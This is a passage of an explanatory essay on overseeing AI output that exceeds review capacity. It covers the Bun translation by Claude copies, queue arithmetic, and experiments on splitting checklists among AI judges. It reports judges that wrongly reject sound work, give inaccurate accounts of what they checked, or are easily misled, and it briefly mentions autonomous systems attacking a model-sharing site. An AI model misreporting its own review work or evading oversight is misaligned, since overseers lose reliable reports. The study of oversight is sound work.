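# Oversight capacity when an AI produces more output than reviewers can read

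## What happens when an AI produces more than its reviewers can read?

In practice, overseeing an AI system means that someone examines its output for faults and decides whether to accept it. When people wrote the material, they wrote slowly enough for others to keep up, but AI systems now produce computer code, mathematical proofs and research reports far faster than anyone can read them. The shortage of review capacity is clearest in software, where AI tools write most of the new code at some companies and every change leaves a dated record that researchers can study. Legislatures had the same problem before AI. Their members vote on many more bills than they can read, so they send each bill to a specialist committee and often accept its judgment.

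*Output* is any material that someone may need to check. A *reviewer* is a person or another AI model that examines output and returns a verdict on it. The *principal* is the person or body that makes the final decision and relies on reviewers to make it, as a legislature relies on its committees.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator had an AI model translate all of it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the Zig original at 535,496 lines without comments. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, finished the translation in 11 days, with about 64 of them working at once at the peak. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.)

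Assuming a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour, reading the old program's 535,496 lines once would take about 1,785 hours, or 45 working weeks. Skimming would be faster. The change that Sumner had to accept or reject added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 3,360 hours, or 84 weeks, to read at the same rate. The two counts are not quite comparable because the first excludes comments. In the fastest stretch, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping pace with that would take 260 people reading without a break.

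Sumner, the principal in this case, did not try to read all the code. For each copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others received only the resulting change, with instructions to assume it was wrong and find out how. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, had to pass on every platform. Sumner read a lot of the Rust code alongside the Zig code and checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies before he merged the work. By July he knew of 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), and his team had fixed them all.

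For a change of that size, 19 known regressions is a good result, though there may be others that nobody has noticed. The result depended on tests that were written in a third language and carried over unchanged, so much of the checking existed before the AI wrote any code. Few principals who receive a new program or a research report have a million ready-made checks to run on it.

### Why the backlog grows

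*Review capacity* is the amount of output that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. If ten engineers each spend eight hours a week on review, and a proper examination takes one hour per item, the team can review 80 items a week. If AI tools push arrivals to 109 a week, the backlog grows by 29 items a week. After a year it stands at about 1,500, and a new item waits almost 19 weeks for review.

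In general, with *A* items arriving each week, *R* reviewers giving *H* hours each, and *s* hours of scrutiny per item, the backlog changes every week by

*A* − (*R* × *H*) ÷ *s*.

While that number is positive, the backlog grows without limit. If the team gains no reviewers and no hours, and arrivals do not fall, the team can only change *s*. The team in the example has to cut its review time from an hour to 44 minutes per item. If arrivals double, it has 30 minutes per item, and if they rise tenfold, six. People facing a long queue tend to speed up even if nobody decides that they should. At some point review becomes *rubber-stamping*, which means approving output without examining it enough to find its faults, even though the queue looks healthy again.

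Simply comparing average arrivals with review capacity understates the problem in two ways. First, items sent back for revision must be reviewed again. If a fifth of all reviews end in a request for revision, the average item passes through review 1.25 times; at two fifths, it is 1.67 times. Sloppier output therefore uses more review capacity, even when reviewers catch every fault. Second, arrivals are uneven, so waits lengthen well before the average load reaches capacity. In the textbook model of a single queue with random arrivals and random service times, the average time from arrival to verdict is one divided by the spare capacity. If the team can review 80 items a week, that is a sixteenth of a week when 64 arrive, a quarter when 76 arrive and a full week when 79 arrive.

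*Decision load* is the number of separate verdicts that one reviewer must return in one sitting or, for an AI model, in one call. Fifty small changes may take as long to read as one enormous change, but they require fifty verdicts instead of one. Extra review hours raise capacity without necessarily lowering decision load.

### Evidence that review has become the constraint

Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that engineering directors began to talk in January 2026 about the bottleneck moving from writing code to reviewing it. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding tool, described the same shift in a June talk reported by O'Reilly. She said that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, but verification, code review and security did.

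In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, and used Microsoft's internal records to date each developer's first use of AI tools. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. The older comparison group matters because by 2025 many apparent non-users were using AI privately. The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

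| Measure | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects touched | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Producing 17 times as much code led to only 1.3 times as many releases. To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues model each stage of production as combining material from the previous stage with the human effort needed to process it. The elasticity of substitution measures how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. It ranges from zero, where no substitution is possible, to infinity, where either input can fully replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to no substitution.

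A small calculation gives a feel for that number. Give the two inputs equal weight (for illustration only) and set both to 1 before AI arrives. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for the stage's output *Y*, from incoming material *X* and human effort *L*, is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*L*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *L* stays at 1 and *X* doubles, *Y* rises by 21%. Even if *X* grows without limit, *Y* rises by only 26%, so nearly all the extra code past the first doubling is waiting for people.

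The estimate supports the claim that human effort limits AI's output, but it doesn't show that reading is the main thing people lack time for. The 0.25 covers all the human stages, including deciding what to build and when to release it. Some of the 17-fold increase may also be padding, since AI can write a long program where a short one would do.

Chen and Stratton (2026) study review more directly in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They use data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and estimate the effects of AI tools from differences in when firms adopted them. In their August version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Completed work, measured by tickets closed once code is in use, showed no statistically significant rise, and they could rule out a rise above 12%. Reviews took longer, more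 changes needed revision and reviewers wrote more comments.

A November update to the paper covered 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that pull requests now rose by 35.7% and completed work by 13.7%, a borderline result. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Woodruff, who writes on software design, had argued earlier that week that most teams in this position end up rubber-stamping, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. The firms had shifted labour from coding, where it fell by an estimated 22.7%, to review, where it rose by 43.4%, with no significant change in bug reports. Lines of code rose by 44%, so these estimates suggest that review labour per line hardly changed.

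These firms raised *R* × *H*, the hours available for review in the queue arithmetic, and it worked. But this is hard to repeat for long, because someone already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews in the same data, and a firm cannot quickly hire people who know its code. Chen and Stratton's model, as Woodruff relays it, projects that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its present pace, compared with a rise of 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. These projections are uncertain, but the gap between them is a fair measure of the pressure managers will feel to make review faster, or to make it look faster.

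*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer had called in June 2025 for a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer. The firm reached that target in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

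Approval without comment looks like rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that automated reviewers had already raised the obvious points. He and colleagues found that the rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, which somewhat supports the second explanation. However, both rates count only faults that somebody found, and people who examine less also find less. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a firm can absorb a rise of about a third by reassigning staff, while a doubling may be too large for that to work. Data from one company is weak evidence of where the limit is.

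Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said that pull requests had grown in size. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits from the 45% finding. Some other answers are more useful. While 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail. Only 22% said that their organisations track the defects that reach production, and the rest would have trouble telling whether their reviewers were getting worse.

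Even the best-equipped AI developers still need people to work on most of what their systems write. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figure doesn't show how much of the code anyone read, because a person can steer a change without reviewing it.

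### Too long to read, or too hard to judge

People often use "overload" to describe two different problems. The output may be too long, so that a competent reviewer would find the fault with enough time but does not have that time. Or it may be too difficult, so that the reviewer could study it for a month and still not know whether it was right. Even a forty-line proof can be too difficult if it comes from an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. One can distinguish the two problems by asking whether the same reviewer's verdict would improve with unlimited time.

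Two of the regressions in Bun illustrate the difference. In Zig, the `assert` that Bun used is an ordinary function, so any instruction inside it always runs. Rust's similar `debug_assert!` does not run in the version that users receive, and neither does any instruction inside it. One of these lines in Bun contained a necessary instruction, so after the translation a feature for reloading web pages broke in certain cases. Sumner prints the old and new code together, and they look so similar that a reader who did not know the rule could have missed the fault even after a long comparison. The other regression came from a placeholder. Where the Zig code calculated the size of a block of memory, the Rust code used the number 64, with a comment marking it as a stand-in until a later phase of the work. This cut the number of file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects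 ran into the limit. A reviewer could have caught this fault without special knowledge of Rust by reading the line and remembering to come back to it.

Adding reviewers of the same kind can solve the problem of having too much output to read, but it does little when the output is too difficult for them to judge. The principal then needs a better reviewer, or output in a form that a weaker one can check. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change will spread, and longer hours alone would not give reviewers that context.

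Volume and difficulty affect each other, so nobody can treat volume as an entirely separate problem. Difficult items take longer, so a few of them can use up the capacity meant for many easy ones. A hurried reviewer may not notice that an item is difficult, and in the same survey 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. When several people each read part of something long, a fault in how the parts fit together becomes hard for any of them to judge, even if one person with time to read the whole would have found it easy.

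### Four ways to respond

The arithmetic also gives a list of what a principal can do once the reviewers are fully occupied. Let *f* be the fraction of items that anyone examines. The backlog stays under control only if

*f* × *A* × *s* ≤ *R* × *H*.

The principal can have reviewers examine each item less thoroughly, which lowers *s*. This happens by default when nobody makes a choice, and reviewers then miss the faults that take longest to find. Alternatively, reviewers can examine some items properly and let the others pass, which lowers *f*. Sumner did this when he read much of the Rust code but not all of it. The quality of the oversight then depends on how well reviewers choose which items to examine.

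A third option is to divide the work among more reviewers, each checking one part of the output or one kind of fault. Specialists may need less time per item, and AI models can add to *R* in a way that hiring cannot. But no reviewer sees the whole, and the principal has to rely on verdicts without checking them, as legislatures have long done. The last option is to reduce *A* by having the AI submit less, or to have it submit work that takes less time to check. Either way, the principal gives up some of the speed that was the reason for using the AI.

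## Does dividing the checks among several AI reviewers help?

Researchers proposed ways to break a large judgement into smaller ones years before AI systems wrote code at today's speed. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer them, the person combines the answers, and the model learns from the result. The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies can do better than one copy alone. The paper tested it only on five toy problems, with a hand-written program doing the splitting. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested having two models argue before a human judge, who follows a single line of argument instead of every possible one. Debate works only if lying is harder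 than refuting a lie. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants that have learned narrow tasks help a person evaluate a broader one. It assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, and that the person's list of things to judge leaves nothing out. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied the idea of splitting up a task to whole novels. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries until one covered the book, and people could rate each step without reading the rest. This assumes that a model can do each part of the task independently of the others.

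*Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) measured whether one AI judge with a long list of checks does worse than several that share the list. None of the papers discussed above measured this.

### How the test worked

In the main tests, a judge received a piece of work and a checklist of criteria. Human experts had already assessed the work on each criterion, but the judge never saw their answers. *Sharding* means splitting a checklist into groups of criteria and giving each group to a separate reviewer or model call. Akinwande and colleagues split only the checklist, so every call still received the whole piece of work.

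They defined four arrangements. The table illustrates them with invented round numbers: 100 checks, a panel of ten judges, and a basic budget of 1,000 tokens per call. (Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write.)

| Arrangement | Calls | Checks per call | Tokens per call | Total tokens | Tokens per check in each call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
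| One judge with the full budget | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Several judges who each check everything | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Checks divided among judges | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

Ten judges who share the list might do better than one ordinary judge simply because together they use ten times the budget. Comparing the panel with a single judge that has the panel's total budget controls for this. Both have the same budget per check, but the single judge must return 100 verdicts in one call, while each panel member returns ten. Any remaining advantage for the panel should therefore come from each judge having fewer verdicts to return.

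The budgets matched less exactly in the grading experiments, where they limited how much a judge could write. The full-budget judge's limit stopped rising at 8,000 tokens, while on a list of 116 criteria, a panel with one criterion per call could write up to 1,500 tokens on each and read the work 116 times. However, the full-budget judge also had an instruction to go through the criteria one at a time, so it benefited from a better prompt as well as more room to write.

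The study measures agreement with the experts by *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck. Let *p*ₒ be the share of criteria on which the judge and the experts agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose the experts pass 90% of the criteria and a judge passes all of them without checking. They agree on 90% of the criteria, but chance alone would produce the same figure, so kappa is zero. If the judge and the experts each pass half of the criteria, chance agreement is 50%. In that case, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6, 90% gives 0.8, and perfect agreement gives 1.

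### Research replications

The first tests used PaperBench, a collection of attempts to replicate AI research that experts had graded against long checklists. Akinwande and colleagues took one submission with 116 criteria and made checklists of different lengths from them. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study, and each call in the divided panel checked one criterion.

| Criteria in the list | Divided | One judge | One judge, full budget |
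|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.708 |
| 16 | 0.731 | 0.671 | 0.691 |
| 32 | 0.757 | 0.569 | 0.636 |
| 64 | 0.746 | 0.599 | 0.632 |
| 116 | 0.789 | 0.604 | 0.598 |

With all 116 criteria, dividing the checks among several AI judges gave a kappa (agreement with experts, corrected for chance) of 0.789, compared with 0.604 for one judge and 0.598 for one judge with the full budget. If the AI and the experts each passed half of the criteria, they would disagree on about 12 criteria with the checks divided and about 23 with one judge.

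The single judge scored about the same with 116 criteria as with eight, but the benefit of the larger budget disappeared as the list grew. The divided column shows how noisy the scores are. Every call in it had exactly one criterion, however long the list was, yet the scores range from 0.731 to 0.789, so differences of a few hundredths between single cells mean little. Across all five lengths, division beat the full-budget judge by a much larger margin of 0.142, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.107 to 0.178.

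Three other Claude models also did better on this submission with divided checks. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.59 as a single judge, 0.65 with the full budget, and 0.75 with divided checks. The more capable Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 as a single judge and 0.75 with the full budget, so dividing the checks let the weaker model match Opus's full-budget score. A principal who cannot get a better reviewer may be able to make up some of the difference by giving the current one less to decide at a time.

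On another submission, with 174 criteria, dividing the checks improved Sonnet's kappa from 0.046 to 0.165, but that is still not far above chance. Most of the problems with those verdicts had nothing to do with the length of the list, and a principal who relied on the divided panel would still have received poor reviews.

When the list of criteria is short, having a single judge fill in a well-structured form seems to work about as well as dividing the list. Akinwande and colleagues had one judge fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each criterion. With 16 criteria, Opus 4.8 scored 0.671 this way and 0.690 with the list divided into groups of four, which is no clear difference. With 116 criteria, it scored 0.570 with the table, slightly worse than the 0.619 it scored as a single judge giving plain verdicts, and 0.743 with the list divided.

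### Legal work and clinical trials

The second set of tests used legal documents that practising lawyers had graded. The judges had to read the underlying contracts, which had a median length of 34,000 tokens and a maximum of 183,000. In these tests, the single judge did get worse as the number of criteria per call increased. Opus 4.8's kappa was 0.672 with four criteria, stayed near that level up to 12, and fell to 0.625 with 16 and 0.538 with 20. Sonnet 4.6's kappa began to fall at about 12.

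On the full checklists, division into groups of four gave Opus 4.8 a kappa of 0.655, compared with 0.612 for one judge and 0.628 for one judge with the full budget. The 0.027 advantage over the full-budget judge would mean between one and two extra correct verdicts per hundred if both sides passed half of the criteria. There were only thirteen legal tasks, and the confidence interval, from 0.002 to 0.052, barely excludes zero. Sonnet's advantage over its full-budget version was larger, at 0.039, but varied so much from task to task that it could be chance. Like the research replications, the legal results favor dividing the checks, but on their own they would not justify much extra expense.

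For the third set, experts had answered a standard list of 22 questions about each clinical trial report. Reviewers of medical evidence use this list to judge how likely a trial's result is to be biased. Only the weakest judge, Haiku 4.5, gained from division. Its kappa rose from 0.340 with all the questions in one call to 0.416 with one question per call, while the full budget left it at 0.340. Sonnet 4.6 did no better with any group size. Opus 4.8 scored 0.053 lower with the questions divided than with one judge and the full budget, and the interval for this difference excludes zero.

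### When division did nothing

In three further tests, dividing the list brought no benefit, each time for a different reason.

In one test, Opus 4.8 had to identify the faulty code changes in bundles of up to 64. The changes were unrelated, and Opus 4.8 could assess each one by reading it. It became slightly better at telling good changes from bad ones as the bundle grew, and splitting the bundle made it slightly worse. Another test involved checking whether statements in short biographies agreed with the subject's Wikipedia article. Each comparison was easy, and agreement did not clearly fall as the number of statements per call rose, even at 30.

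In the last test, Haiku 4.5 had to find the wrong answers among two-digit multiplications. With 64 of them in one call, its kappa was 0.51 because it lacked room to do the sums. Dividing them among several judges raised kappa to 0.97, but a single judge scored a perfect 1.00 when given a larger budget and told to work step by step, so a panel was unnecessary.

A judge with a long list of criteria is not necessarily overloaded. Dividing the checks helped most when a judge would otherwise have had to apply many criteria that each required some understanding of a large piece of work. A principal can test for overload by checking whether the judge's agreement with experts falls as the list grows, and whether a larger budget restores it.

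### How many checks per call

Giving each check its own call divides the work most finely, but it was wasteful. Sonnet 4.6 read 1,155,404 input tokens and scored 0.734 when it checked the 116 criteria one at a time. With groups of 32, it read 50,524 tokens, about one twenty-third as many, and scored 0.860. Nearly all of this reduction comes from reading the submission four times instead of 116. A single judge scored 0.697.

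This result also partly addresses the concern about unequal budgets. At the study's usual limit of 1,500 tokens per call, four calls could produce 6,000 tokens in total, less than the full-budget judge's 8,000, so a larger writing allowance cannot explain why groups of 32 did well.

Giving a judge 32 checks per call may be better than one because a judge that sees a single criterion can look too hard for a problem. In the arithmetic test, dividing a list of eight multiplications cut kappa from 1.00 to 0.52, and Akinwande and colleagues report that very short lists with generous budgets led the model to overthink and raise false alarms. Seeing several criteria together might also show a judge how strict each one is meant to be, though the study did not test this.

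The exact figure of 0.860 should be treated with some caution, because the same model scored only 0.729 in a separate run on the same submission with 32 randomly drawn criteria in one call. The gap may be due to chance or to which criteria share a call. A group size of 32 also won't suit every model and task. Haiku needed one or two clinical questions per call, and Opus 4.8 managed about 16 legal criteria before its agreement dropped sharply. To find the right size for a new kind of work, a principal needs to try several group sizes on a sample that experts have already graded.

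### Why a larger budget cannot replace a shorter list

Akinwande and colleagues explain their results with a formula for the chance that a judge catches a fault:

chance of catching a fault = ρ × *g*(*b*/*n*) × *h*(*n*).

Here *b* is the budget of one call and *n* is the number of decisions it must return. The first factor, ρ, is recoverability, the chance that the evidence could reveal the fault. The second, *g*, rises with the budget per decision. The third, *h*, depends only on *n*. It stays near 1 until *n* exceeds the judge's capacity, then falls.

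The following values for the earlier example of 100 checks are invented. The value of ρ is 0.9. The value of *g* is 0.6 at ten tokens per check, 0.95 at 100 tokens and never more than 1, and *h* is 1 for ten checks but 0.5 for 100.

| Arrangement | ρ | *g* | *h* | Chance of catching a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 1,000 tokens | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 27% |
| One judge, 10,000 tokens | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 43% |
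| One judge, unlimited tokens | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Ten judges with ten checks and 1,000 tokens each | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 86% |

A larger token budget raises only *g*, which is already close to its ceiling at 10,000 tokens. No budget can raise the single judge's chance of catching a fault above ρ × *h*, or 45%. Shortening the list raises this limit by raising *h*. Neither change helps with the tenth of the faults that the evidence cannot reveal.

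The formula assumes this conclusion because it treats budget and load as separate factors, so the conclusion needs support from data. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on the multiplication task, again with Haiku 4.5, by varying the list length and the budget independently. Kappa was 0.645 with eight sums and 16 tokens for each, and 0.615 with 32 sums and 128 tokens for each, so eight times the budget per sum did not make up for a list four times as long. Multiplying one factor for load by one for budget accounted for 91% of the variation in the results, but there were only twelve results to fit, and the formula had a free value for each list length and each budget. It therefore describes this one task reasonably well but is a weak basis for prediction. A better prompt can also remove a load problem that more tokens alone do not, as the perfect score with step-by-step instructions showed.

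Other research gives some support to the idea that a model has a capacity it can exceed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites work by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 instructions at once, each to include a certain keyword. The strongest models followed the instructions steadily up to a point, then declined more sharply. The formula gives *h* the same shape, although following instructions is a different task from judging someone else's work.

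The formula covers only missed faults, which were not the main problem in ordinary use. In one audit, Sonnet 4.6 had to report which criteria it had actually checked. On two submissions with long lists, it reported checking 16% and 27% of the criteria. It missed no faults, but it wrongly rejected 74% and 88% of the criteria that the experts had passed. On the submission with 116 criteria, it reported checking everything and still wrongly rejected 29%. A model's account of its own checking may be unreliable, but the pattern of errors doesn't depend on that account. When an overloaded judge rejects by default, it guards against missed faults but also sends sound work back for revision, which uses up review capacity. Overloaded judges are also easier to mislead into accepting bad work, though having an opposing advocate argue against each claim reduces this problem.

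### Smaller pieces and opposing sides

Splitting each criterion as well as the list is closer to the 2018 proposals, but it lowered agreement more often than it raised it. Akinwande and colleagues had one call break a criterion into two to four sub-checks, had judges answer these, and had a final call turn the answers into a verdict without rereading the work. On the main replication submission, this added 0.118 to Sonnet's kappa on top of the gain from dividing the list. Across eleven combinations of judge and material, however, splitting criteria lowered agreement in seven, made almost no difference in one and raised it in three. Agreement fell most on clinical and legal work. On the clinical questions, splitting also made judges less likely to answer that the report gave no information, which was often the experts' answer.

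Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) offer a theory in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that helps explain this. They consider a person with a fixed amount of effort who can make one large check or a series of small ones, and who rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. Each extra check gives the person another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one by mistake, and it leaves less effort for the other checks. Splitting helps only if the small checks are easier by enough to outweigh these drawbacks. Suppose a criterion is split into three sub-checks, all of which must pass, and a judge passes good work on each one 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will pass good work on all three only 73% of the time. If a single check of the whole criterion would have done better than that, splitting has made the judge more likely to reject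 good work.

Having judges argue opposite sides worked a little better. One judge looked for evidence that the criteria were met, another demanded proof, and a further call settled any criterion on which they disagreed. Across four replication submissions, Opus 4.8 with a divided list beat the full-budget judge by 0.098. The advantage rose to 0.147 with opposed judges whose disputes were settled, but only to 0.111 when the judges were neutral. On legal work, neither addition improved on plain division. Since each disputed criterion costs about twice as much, plain division is the sensible starting point when nobody is trying to deceive the judge.

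### Judges from other developers

All the judges in these tests were Claude models. Evidence from other model families is less direct, because nobody has repeated the full comparison with them using matched budgets.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models from several developers on 2,458 checks with human answers. They found that putting several checks in one call saved work but lowered accuracy. Even with one check per call, the best model still made errors. Its accuracy, weighting met and unmet criteria equally, was 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding work. The human annotators scored about the same, at 94.5% and 90.5%.

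A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria are in the call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which the open-weight model Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations twice, once with each criterion in its own call and once with up to ten together. Individual verdicts matched 89% of the time, but the whole set matched for only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain this, since repeating the same evaluation gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time. The experiment didn't compare the verdicts with those of experts, so it doesn't show which method was more often right. The paper's alternative to sharding is to train a judge to give the same verdicts on a whole list as it would give one by one. This training raised the share of fully matching sets from 22% to 59% for a smaller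 Qwen3 model judging answers to scientific questions, but it brought no improvement for Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations.

The main contrary evidence comes from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They ran judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 checks, both one criterion at a time and with the whole list at once, and their main conclusions were the same either way. However, their lists were short, averaging about five criteria for each piece of work. If capacity works as Akinwande and colleagues suggest, five criteria should rarely overload a current model. The two results are therefore compatible, but they don't firmly settle whether a principal with ten or fifteen checks should divide them. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that different judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what a panel gains from agreement among its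 members.

### A checklist written in advance and a document short enough to read

Each of these tests began with a list of things to check. Professionals had drawn up the list beforehand for the replications, the legal work and the clinical trials, so much of the hard thinking was done before any judge started, as with Bun's ready-made tests. Without such a list, someone first has to decide what could be wrong with the output, and dividing a list among more judges does not help find faults that are missing from it. Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 that if dividing an evaluation leaves out some aspect of the result, an AI system that learns from the evaluation may do anything with that aspect.

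The judges could also see the whole piece of work, and earlier experiments suggest how much this helped. Wu and colleagues divided novels into passages for a model to summarize. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Such errors grew as the model combined summaries. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others, where each human judge saw one step of an argument. The judges could identify some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

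The longest contract in the legal tests was 183,000 tokens. The Bun translation would be about 55 times as long, at roughly ten million tokens if each line averages ten. Even if a model could take in that much at once, having every judge read all of it would be very expensive. The principal therefore has to divide the material as well as the checks, so each reviewer sees only part of it.

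## Where should the boundaries between reviewers be drawn?

A reviewer's *remit* is the part of the output, or the kind of problem, that they are responsible for. When the output is too long for everyone to read in full, the principal can set remits by part, by kind of problem or by stage of the work. Each choice makes different demands on the reviewers and misses different faults. As an example, consider a program of 300,000 lines, which would take one careful reader 1,000 hours at the earlier rate of 300 lines an hour.

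### Parts, problems and stages

Dividing by part gives each reviewer one module of a program or one chapter of a report. If 12 reviewers take 25,000 lines each, each of them reads for about 83 hours, and every line is read once. This makes good use of people who know one area well. In Chen and Stratton's data, engineers already familiar with the code did most of the reviewing. Reviewers miss faults that arise when two modules rest on conflicting assumptions about each other. A reviewer may also lack the training to see certain faults in their own module. For example, an engineer who knows the payments code well may know nothing about privacy law.

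If review is divided by kind of problem, one reviewer checks security, another correctness, another legal issues and another safety. This uses each reviewer's professional expertise, and a security specialist can follow an attack from one module into the next. OpenAI took this approach when it arranged outside tests of GPT-5. According to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, the risk areas included long-horizon autonomy, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity.

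The drawback is that every specialist may need to read everything. Four specialists would spend a total of 4,000 hours on the example program instead of 1,000. In practice they skip what looks irrelevant, and a module that the lawyer wrongly skips gets no legal review. Faults also arise when fixing one problem causes another. A security reviewer might ask the company to keep visitor logs for a year to trace intruders, when the lawyer has approved the program on the understanding that it deletes personal data after 30 days.

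Reviewers can be divided by stage, with one examining the design, another the draft and another the release. The design reviewer needs to understand how the whole system should work but may have only twenty pages to read. The draft reviewer reads the code, and the release reviewer reads test results and plans for use. Faults typically arise under this division when an assumption stops being true. For example, a design reviewer might accept a tool with no login page because only staff will use it. A year later, a release reviewer might open it to the public because all the tests pass.

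Later reviewers can also overestimate the AI because they see its work after correction. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. In his worked example, an AI gets about 67% of items right and a reviewer catches and corrects 70% of its errors, so later reviewers see work that is about 90% correct. If they give the AI more freedom on that basis, they are crediting it with the first reviewer's skill. This is a theoretical model, but keeping a record of the AI's uncorrected output is a simple remedy.

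Reviewing only the last stage is worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. One was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, sells this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but a test of the finished model still can't prevent harm done earlier in development.

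### Cutting where the parts interact least

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, offered a way to think about where to draw boundaries in a system in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. One of his examples was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, thick walls between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures within each room even out in hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. Someone predicting one room's temperature over the next hour can safely ignore the other rooms. Over a week, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

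If a program is nearly decomposable, a reviewer can judge one module from its own code plus a short description of what the other modules send it. However, somebody has to check that the description is true.

When the parts interact, the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. With *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 12 parts have 66 pairs and 24 parts have 276. If each of 12 reviewers takes one part, nobody is responsible for checking any of the 66 pairs. Giving each reviewer more parts helps a little. Four reviewers with three parts each would cover 12 pairs in total, leaving 54 uncovered.

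Most of those pairs may not matter. Suppose that only 15 of the 66 interact. In a nearly decomposable system, a principal who groups the parts well might keep both parts of a pair with the same reviewer in 12 of the 15 cases, leaving three pairs to assign separately. If the principal groups the parts at random, the reviewers read the same number of lines, but each pair has a 12 in 66 chance of sharing a reviewer, so on average only about three of the 15 pairs share one and about 12 do not.

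A principal can look for the right groups by recording which modules call each other, use the same files or have needed changing together. These records miss interactions that nobody intended. Simon's criterion also concerns how much the parts interact, not how much damage an interaction can do, and two modules that almost never affect each other can still produce the worst fault in the system.

### A fault that neither reviewer can see

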